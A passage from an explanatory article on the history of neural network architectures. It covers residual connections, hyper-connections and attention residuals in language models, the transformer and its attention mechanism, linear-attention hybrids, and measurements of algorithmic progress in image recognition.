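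In the original design, each block applied a nonlinear function after the addition, setting negative numbers to zero, so even the unscaled path didn't always pass its input on unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues moved normalization and the nonlinear function to the start of the branch. With 110 layers, this reduced the error only slightly, from 6.61% to 6.37%, but with 1,001 layers the error fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. On ImageNet, going from 152 to 200 layers had raised the old design's error from 21.3% to 21.8%, whereas the new design's error fell from 21.1% to 20.7%. The 200-layer network took about three weeks to train on eight graphics chips.

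### How deep is a residual network?

The expanded gradient has one term for every choice of which blocks to skip, so a network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) investigated which of these paths matter. Deleting any one layer from a trained 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network hardly changed the error, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting more blocks, or swapping their order, raised the error gradually. An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, behaves the same way.

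Most paths go through about half of the network's 54 blocks. But the gradient shrinks with every block it passes through, and Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that training used mainly short paths. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, which is not a significant difference.

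Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid the problem of sending a gradient through great depth by providing short routes, rather than solving it. The retraining supports their account of how the network learns. It doesn't show that a 23-block network would have done as well, because the selection of blocks changed from batch to batch and all 54 were trained.

### Doing without skip connections

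If short routes are what matters, there may be other ways to provide them. *DiracNets* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2017) built the identity into each layer's weights, so each layer starts out nearly copying its input and needs no separate shortcut. These networks nearly matched residual networks on ImageNet. The method slowed training slightly but added no computation after training, because the extra terms then merge into the ordinary weights.

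They also argued that the benefit of residual networks comes from greater capacity rather than from depth. A 28-layer DiracNet with wide layers matched the accuracy of the 1,001-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The argument looks right for small photographs in ten classes, at least at extreme depths. It is weaker for ImageNet, where going from 18 to 34 layers helped a great deal.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) takes a related view, attributing the success of residual networks to easier training rather than a greater power to represent functions. It traces the easier training to the combination of skip connections, batch normalization and the nonlinear activation function. Its method, Deep Kernel Shaping, tries to reproduce those favourable starting conditions by design. Neither method displaced the skip connection, which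 requires only one addition and already worked.

### Residual paths in language models

Large language models still use the shortcut. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The stream therefore grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and each new addition is small by comparison. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, call the result dilution, meaning that later layers have trouble recovering what an early layer contributed.

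Some evidence suggests that a language model's later layers do less than its earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that deeper models generally scored higher among 132 openly available ones, though this may be partly because deeper models tend to be larger in other ways too. After examining what the layers compute, they concluded that current models underuse the second half. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied the Qwen-2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger models made effective use of more layers, but these were about the same share of the total. Models did not use more layers on harder problems, and versions trained to reason at length before answering did not use more layers either.

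Added depth still helps, but much of it is wasted. Researchers are therefore trying to redesign the residual path, which had hardly changed in ten years.

### Hyper-connections and attention over depth

Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of *X* are the streams, each layer computes

X_new = M X + w F(r X)

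The reading weights *r* combine the four streams into one input for the layer, the writing weights *w* distribute the layer's output among the streams, and the 4×4 matrix *M* mixes the streams. The layer, which does nearly all the arithmetic, stays the same size.

The mixing matrix brings back the problem of the scaled shortcut. After many layers, the direct path is the product of all the mixing matrices, and nothing keeps that product near the identity matrix. In *mHC* (2025), Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model with 27 billion weights this way. The product amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 steps.

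Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces the entries of *M* to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose two streams hold 3 and 5, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. They become 3.2 and 4.8, and the total is still 8. The product of any number of such matrices has the same properties, so the total stays fixed through the whole network. The model approximates the constraint by alternately rescaling rows and columns 20 times. With mHC, the largest amplification dropped to about 1.6.

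Compared with ordinary residual connections, mHC lowered the 27-billion-weight model's loss by 0.021. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rose from 59.0% to 63.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. Training took 6.7% longer. The advantage shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 to 27 billion weights.

DeepSeek uses mHC in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and other laboratories have adopted it too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses mHC with a smaller writing scale to stop repeated amplification from producing extreme values deep in the network.

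Attention residuals, from the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, give each layer a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers, with learned weights, instead of their plain sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a naive version, which stores all those outputs, triples the memory that training needs for saved values. The model it describes therefore sums layer outputs in groups of eight and averages over the groups.

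Qin and colleagues compared these designs with their own extension, which runs several such averages in parallel. The gains in the table are averaged over four model sizes, and the benchmark score is averaged over 12 tests.

| Residual path | Loss, 18 billion weights | Benchmark score, 28 billion weights | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.799 | 44.6 | 1 |
| mHC | 1.776 | 47.4 | 1.30 |
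| Attention residuals | 1.769 | 49.4 | 1.35 |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | 1.750 | 52.4 | 1.58 |

They also note that mHC and attention residuals have both worked in models with around a trillion weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

These gains count only arithmetic (FLOPs), but four streams also require moving more numbers in and out of memory. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, found that mHC added less than 1% to the arithmetic but 7% to 27% to the training time. If the same slowdown applied to the models in the table, the gain of 1.30 would fall to between 1.02 and 1.21 when measured in training time.

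Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately. In a model with 15 billion weights, the loss was 1.678 with standard connections, 1.659 with mHC and 1.660 with four streams and no mixing. The constrained matrix, the main novelty of mHC, therefore contributed almost nothing. Xie and colleagues had reported that mixing produced 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement from hyper-connections, but they had tested unconstrained mixing and had added it before the learned reading and writing weights. Zhang and colleagues found that either unconstrained mixing or the learned weights could supply most of the benefit alone, so whichever one researchers add first appears to produce most of the improvement.

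Without mixing, each stream is again a plain sum, with the unscaled path that He and colleagues defended in 2016. A streamlined version, SimpleHC, added only 2.4% to the training time at the largest size Zhang and colleagues timed.

### Depth as a form of scale

Each added layer brings more weights and arithmetic, so depth is one way to scale up a network, along with wider layers and more data. Before 2015, adding layers had stopped improving accuracy. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the arithmetic but raised the plain network's error by 0.6 percentage points. With shortcuts, the same doubling lowered the error by almost 3 points.

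This makes it hard to separate the shortcut's contribution from that of scale. At 18 layers, its compute-equivalent gain, judged by final error, was about 1, so a laboratory that had tried shortcuts only at that depth would have had little reason to keep them. At 34 layers the gain can't be calculated, because neither plain network got down to 25% error, and the larger one had the higher error. A wider plain network might have reached 25%, as the DiracNet result suggests, but He and colleagues didn't train one.

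## The transformer

Residual networks made it practical to add layers, but the leading networks for text still read one token at a time, which left most of a modern chip idle during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network in which each token takes information directly from the others, so training can process all the tokens in a sequence at once.

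### Reading one token at a time

An LSTM keeps two lists of numbers as it reads, a memory *c* and an output *h*. At token *t* it updates both:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here *g* is new content. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the memory to output. The network computes all four from the current token and the previous output, h_(t−1).

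Because of that last dependence, the steps can't run in parallel. Although the whole training text is available from the start, the LSTM can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. A layer needs 1,000 consecutive steps to process 1,000 tokens, and each step is too small to make full use of a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once. Training on many texts at the same time uses more of the chip, but as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

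Distant text is also hard to use, since anything the network stores from the first token has to survive every later update. With a forget gate *f* of 0.99, only 13% of a stored number is left after 200 tokens. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) cut off the earlier text at different points and found that LSTM language models used about 200 tokens of it. Removing everything further back raised perplexity by only about 1%.

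Before the transformer, many translation systems had an attention mechanism, which let the network use information from any word of the source sentence, but nearly all of them combined it with a recurrent network such as an LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to use attention without recurrence.

### Attention for three tokens

A self-attention layer starts with one list of numbers per token. It multiplies each list by three learned tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value goes into the output:

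Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. QKᵀ contains the dot product of each query with each key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the row's total.

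Take the text "The dog barked", with invented numbers:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 10) |
| barked | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (10, 10) |

The query of "barked" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. Raising *e* to these gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output is

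0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 9.1)

A model that learns to predict the next token mustn't see it in advance, so a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero. "Dog" can draw only on "The" and itself, and "The" only on itself:

| Token | Weight on "The" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "barked" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| dog | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | (3.8, 6.2) |
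| barked | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | (3.3, 9.1) |

Within a layer, no row depends on another row's output, so a chip can compute all the rows at once. The layers still run one after another, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. Generating new text is still sequential because each token depends on the ones before it.

Without the division by √d, the weight of "barked" on "dog" in this example would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. The division matters more in real models, where queries are longer and dot products larger. With 64-entry queries and no division, the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token, and its slope would then be so small that gradient descent would learn very little.

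A single set of weights also blurs information from different words, because the output is an average. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own tables and queries of 64 numbers, and combined their outputs. One large head took about the same total arithmetic but gave clearly worse translations.

Unmasked attention ignores word order, so it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sines and cosines, different for every position, to each token's starting list of numbers. A learned pattern worked equally well.

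### Three inventions in one block

After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

It expands a list of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. About two-thirds of the weights in a basic block are here, although attention gets most of the publicity. The complete block is

a = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

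y = LayerNorm(a + FFN(a))

The two additions are residual connections, so these two lines contain all three inventions on Byrnes's list, if layer normalization counts as a form of batch normalization. The 2017 translation system used six blocks to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. The writing blocks had an extra attention layer that drew on the source. Language models such as GPT-2 use only the writing blocks, without the extra layer.

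### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on English-to-German translation, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for training, and on English-to-French, with 36 million. A higher BLEU score means a translation matches a human one more closely. The main LSTM competitor was Google's GNMT, which had eight layers for reading the source sentence and eight for writing the translation, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). Another competitor, ConvS2S, used convolutions. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

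| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The base model trained in 12 hours and the big model in 3.5 days, both on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. On English-to-German translation, the base model beat GNMT by 2.7 BLEU points with a seventh of the compute, and the big model beat it by 3.8 points with the same compute. On English-to-French, the base model scored below every earlier system in the table. The paper gives two French scores for the big model, 41.8 in the table and 41.0 in the text. The lower score would still beat every earlier single model, but not the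 best earlier ensemble.

These compute figures are estimates rather than counts of operations. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip, so the figures count idle time as computing. Part of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from better use of the hardware rather than less arithmetic.

The training recipe was also new. It included dropout, which raised the base model's score by 1.2 BLEU points in a separate test, and label smoothing, which discourages the model from assigning too much probability to the right token. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied the newer techniques to a recurrent network and got better translations than the transformer's in both languages. Networks that combined parts of both designs did better still. At the scale of 2017, then, much of the improvement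 in quality was possible without the new architecture.

### Why the transformer won

People usually give three reasons for the transformer's success: it suits parallel hardware, it gives direct access to distant tokens, and it keeps improving as models and datasets grow very large. The reasons overlap, but each has some separate evidence.

Training recurrent networks in parallel tests whether parallel training explains the transformer's advantage. *ParaRNN* (2025) developed a way to do this for modified LSTMs and for GRUs, a simpler relative, and trained models with up to 7 billion weights. With about 400 million weights, the GRU had a worse perplexity than a transformer (18.56 against 17.00) but did better on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings (38.7% correct against 36.1%). The larger recurrent models were also competitive, and often beat the transformer on tests of this kind.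 This is good evidence that slow training was a large part of the LSTM's problem, though the difference in perplexity suggests that it wasn't all of it.

One explanation for the transformer's advantage is that self-attention gives each token direct access to earlier ones. Information takes about *n* steps to travel between tokens *n* positions apart in an LSTM, but only one step with self-attention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with the same context length. As this explanation would suggest, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use.

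In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) found evidence against the idea that transformers translate better because they have direct access to distant words. Transformers were no better than recurrent networks at making a verb agree with a distant subject, where direct access should have given them a clear advantage. They were distinctly better at working out which sense of an ambiguous word was meant in the source text, and Tang and colleagues took this to mean that they extract meaning better. But a subject and its verb are in the same sentence, well within the 200 tokens or so that an LSTM can use, so direct access may only start to matter in longer texts.

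Vaswani and colleagues couldn't test very large models; their biggest had 213 million weights. Later measurements indicate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the move from LSTMs to transformers as one of only two important scale-dependent changes in language models. But *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernized LSTM scales competitively with transformers, while its computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. The old LSTM's trouble at scale therefore seems to come from its particular design, and perhaps not from recurrence itself. The third reason probably follows in part from the other two, because nobody can train a huge model that uses its chips inefficiently, and a bigger model benefits more from distant text.

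### The cost of long texts

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*² comparisons, or half that with a mask, and doubling the length quadruples the number. Attention takes about *n*² · *d* operations per layer and recurrence about *n* · *d*², where *d* is now the length of each token's list. In 2017, *d* was 512 and sentences were much shorter than 512 tokens, so attention took fewer operations than recurrence. With a million tokens and a mask, each head in each layer makes about 500 billion comparisons.

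Memory is often the tighter limit when people use the model. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens for each new one, the model stores them in a key-value cache, which holds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens

numbers. For one layer with 32 heads of size 128 and a text of 32,768 tokens, that is 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB at two bytes each. A model with 32 such layers needs 16 GiB for a single text, on top of its weights, and every additional user needs another cache. The chip also has to read the cache for each token it generates, and *Every Attention Matters* (2025) identifies this reading as a key limit on speed.

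Multi-query attention (2019) has all the heads share one set of keys and values, which made longer contexts practical but the models somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention (2023) is a compromise in which several heads share a set. If 32 query heads share 8 sets, the cache for the layer described above drops from 512 to 128 MiB. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short, compressed list of numbers per token, from which the layer can reconstruct the keys and values for all its heads. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) estimates that in the model Ring-2.5-1T this makes the cache about 4.5 times smaller than grouped-query attention would. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers such methods very important but can't estimate how much compute they are worth. Their benefits don't show up in a comparison of losses on short texts.

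Neither method reduces the number of comparisons, but sliding-window layers do, because they compare each token only with tokens a limited distance before it. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested this idea. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), 27 of the model's 32 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. At 256K tokens, the cache takes up 5 GiB, compared with 32 GiB if every layer used full attention.

### What is left of the 2017 block

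The transformer's basic design has lasted, though almost every detail within it has changed. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds GPT-2 and the models of 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure. Most published models still alternate attention with feed-forward layers and use residual connections, normalization, and, in at least some layers, multi-head softmax attention.

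Most models now normalize the input of each branch:

a = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = a + FFN(Norm(a))

The 2017 order normalized the sum of the shortcut and the branch's output, so the shortcut was rescaled at every layer. The new order, pre-normalization, leaves the shortcut unchanged, much as Kaiming He and colleagues had recommended for image networks in 2016. Olmo 2 normalizes after attention and after the feed-forward layer, but inside the branch, so the shortcut is also unchanged. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) adds a gate to the residual path and reports that training became much more stable, which allowed a higher learning rate and larger batches, as batch normalization had.

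Rotary position encoding replaced the sines and cosines at the input. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query turns by 50 degrees and the key by 30, the rotations affect their dot product only through the 20-degree difference, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are.

The feed-forward layer now usually has a gate. In SwiGLU, the most common version, the layer computes two expanded lists and passes one through a smooth nonlinear function. It then multiplies the two entry by entry and shrinks the result. Many large models also replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts.

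Sebastian Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counted the attention types in a gallery of 138 open models as of early December 2026. Grouped-query attention or a close variant was used in 96 models, and latent attention in 36. Only four, including GPT-2, used the original form with separate keys and values for every head. The gallery can't include the leading closed models, because their developers don't publish the designs.

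### Hybrids with recurrent layers

Some of these models have brought recurrence back. If the softmax is left out, the output for a query *q* is each value multiplied by the match between *q* and its key, all added together. The sum can be rearranged so that the layer multiplies keys and values first:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = S q, where S = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The table *S* has a fixed size. For "The dog barked", it contains eight numbers:

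| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second entry | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying it by the query of "barked" gives (20, 60), and dividing by the sum of the match scores, 6, gives (3.3, 10), compared with (3.3, 9.1) from softmax attention. The table would still contain eight numbers after a million tokens, so the layer needs no growing cache. This method, called linear attention, is a kind of recurrent network, since each new token updates *S*. Unlike in an LSTM, the update is a sum that doesn't depend on the previous output, so a chip can calculate it for many tokens in parallel.

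Newer versions of linear attention also discard old information. At each step, Gated DeltaNet slightly shrinks the values in its table and removes part of what it had stored under a similar key before adding the new value. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a state of fixed size.

But a fixed-size table can't store everything exactly. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models on toy programs. When a model had to recall one of 128 stored bits, a purely recurrent network was right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, while a transformer was nearly perfect. When the task was to track a long series of changes to a variable, the recurrent network succeeded and the transformer failed. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well at both tasks and was the only model to do well at a third task that combined them.

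Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, then tested this at a realistic size. In April 2026 they published Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights that closely follows their earlier transformer, Olmo 3, except that three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer. Since the two models used about the same compute per token, the compute-equivalent gain was about 1.5 measured by loss and about 2 measured by MMLU. After the next stage of training, on selected higher-quality data, Olmo Hybrid scored 43.1% on the harder MMLU-Pro, against 36.6% for Olmo 3.

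On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Less than half of that difference comes from the architecture, because Merrill and colleagues also changed how they adapted the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9. The layers they replaced used sliding-window attention, so the comparison doesn't show how a hybrid would do against a transformer with full attention throughout.

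Scaling laws fitted to smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, project that the hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, so the improvement would grow with scale. That projection is shaky, because at 10²² FLOPs the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

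Hybrids, which combine attention with linear-attention or other recurrent layers, are no longer rare. They make up 31 of the 138 models in Raschka's gallery, and only one model there, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists hybrids from Alibaba's Qwen team, Nvidia and IBM. The memory savings depend on the length of the text. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) calculates that in the small Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 linear layers and 8 with full attention, the fixed tables take up more space than the cache until the text reaches about 768 tokens. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the hybrid Kimi Linear generates a token in 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 for a model with latent attention.

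The same company's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, has 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with latent attention. Its predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. K3 has no position encoding, since its linear-attention layers are recurrent and process the tokens in order. In K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, the 24 latent-attention layers no longer attend to the whole text. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query.

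The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 at about 2.5 times. That figure includes the effects of the linear attention, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods, so we can't tell from it how much the hybrid design contributed.

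## Image recognition since 2012: architecture, recipe, compute and data

Image recognition is well suited to measuring how much progress came from better algorithms, because researchers have tested their networks on the same photographs for years. They usually used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Comparisons usually started with AlexNet, the convolutional network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition revived interest in neural networks.

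### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less arithmetic a later network needs to do what AlexNet did. They worked at OpenAI, mostly with open-source versions of well-known designs, which they trained on ImageNet from scratch. Their target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the level their own copy of AlexNet reached. The compute a network needs to reach it is

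operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

Every network trained on the same images, so their training compute can be compared by multiplying the number of passes over those images by the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy after 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It needed 44 times less compute (90 × 0.77 = 69.3, compared with 4 × 0.39 = 1.56), which corresponds to the compute required halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improve, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

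These are the networks that set a record when they came out:

| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

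ResNet-50 is not among the record holders. It needed 8 passes through the training data at 3.86 billion operations per image, which is only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet and about half the reduction GoogLeNet had achieved a year earlier. A 50-layer network is too big for such an easy target, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, the compute it needed fell by another factor of 2.1. Residual connections were valuable because they let networks reach accuracies that AlexNet never could, and a target of 79.1% doesn't measure that benefit. Later record holders such as ShuffleNet and EfficientNet do use residual connections and gain from them.

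Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser layers, better-chosen network sizes and automated architecture search. They did few experiments to separate their effects, so the division is mostly guesswork. For example, they attribute a factor of at least 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving to sparser layers, because GoogLeNet's designers had named sparsity as their inspiration. That leaves a factor of at most 5.8 for normalization and residual connections together. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, it didn't learn at all.

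The figure of 44 also depends on details that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly rather than in sudden drops often increased a later network's measured saving by a factor of two to four without much changing its final accuracy. The count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the trial runs behind an automatically designed network such as EfficientNet. It also leaves out prices and how well a program uses its chips. In the DawnBench contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year.

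Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress. It measures gains only after some network has reached the target accuracy, so it leaves out the advances that made the target reachable. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that advances of this kind could reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more. They also tried a higher target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet-B1 reached it four years later with a tenth of the compute, so the compute needed halved every 17 months, almost the same pace as for the lower target.

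More speculatively, they multiplied the 25-fold saving up to 2018 by the growth in compute of the largest training runs in all of AI, about 300,000-fold since 2012. This gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, with about 18 doublings from more compute and fewer than 5 from better algorithms.

### Dividing the credit

A different approach is to collect published results and fit a formula to them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended an existing collection of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each paper, and left out re-implementations and networks that came from automated architecture search. Since few papers report training compute, they estimated it from the architecture and the number of passes, or from the chips and the training time. Their formula for top-1 accuracy is

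accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula gives AlexNet an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, and its real accuracy was about 63%.

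Because the two fractions are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. According to the formula, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images could not have exceeded 86% accuracy, however much compute it used.

By these central estimates, a year of better algorithms added 0.159 to *C*, as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and got an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That interval corresponds to cutting the compute needed by a factor of between 1.4 and 10 each year, and it includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. *GATE* (2025), a model for forecasting the effects of AI automation, still uses the vision estimate, expressed as a rate of about 2.5 times per year.

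At high accuracies, the halving time depends heavily on the target. Using the same formula, Erdil and Besiroglu get 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, and less than one month for 88%. The last figure is so low because, near the data limit, more compute barely helps an old network, so the amount it needs becomes enormous. Hernandez and Brown saw almost no difference between their two targets, probably because ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is about 76%, well below the limit.

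Halving times don't tell us how to divide the total improvement among algorithms, compute and data. That is difficult because the effect of each depends on the others. The four residual and plain networks that He and colleagues trained in 2015 make a good example with two factors, the shortcut and the depth:

| Top-1 error | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

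The error falls by 2.91 percentage points from the plain 18-layer network to the residual 34-layer one. Adding the shortcuts first reduces the error by 0.06 points, and adding the extra layers then reduces it by another 2.85. Adding the layers first raises the error by 0.60 points, and adding the shortcuts then reduces it by 3.51. The shortcuts therefore account for 2% of the total reduction if they are added first and 121% if they are added second.

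The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. The shortcut gets (0.06 + 3.51) / 2 = 1.785 points, or 61%, and the depth gets (2.85 − 0.60) / 2 = 1.125 points, or 39%. These shares add up to the whole improvement and don't favour either factor, but a different averaging rule would give different shares. The 39% also doesn't show that extra depth made the plain network 0.60 points worse.

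Erdil and Besiroglu have three factors, which can be ordered in six ways, and they calculate each factor's contribution from the fitted formula instead of training new networks. The table includes ResNeXt-101 (a later residual network), BiT-L (a very large residual network trained on 300 million images), and two vision transformers, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
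|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms and compute contributed about equally over the whole period, with algorithms ahead in the early years and compute ahead later. For ViT-H/14 the split is nearly even, since eight years of algorithmic progress after AlexNet add 1.27 to *C* and using about 9,000 times the compute adds 1.40. Most of the algorithms' share comes from better use of compute. Better use of data contributed between an eleventh and a quarter as much.

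This table uses the calendar year to measure "algorithms", so the category includes everything that improved over time except the amount of compute and the number of images. A new architecture and a better learning-rate schedule are therefore counted together. The formula also assumes that a year's improvements are scale-invariant, meaning equally valuable at every amount of compute. If a few inventions became more valuable as compute grew, the formula would record this as a steady stream of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the same possibility for language models.

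### Old networks with new training recipes

Training an old network with newer methods is one way to separate the effect of architecture from that of the rest of the recipe. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) did this with ResNet-50 in *ResNet strikes back*, without changing its architecture.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes | Training image size | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
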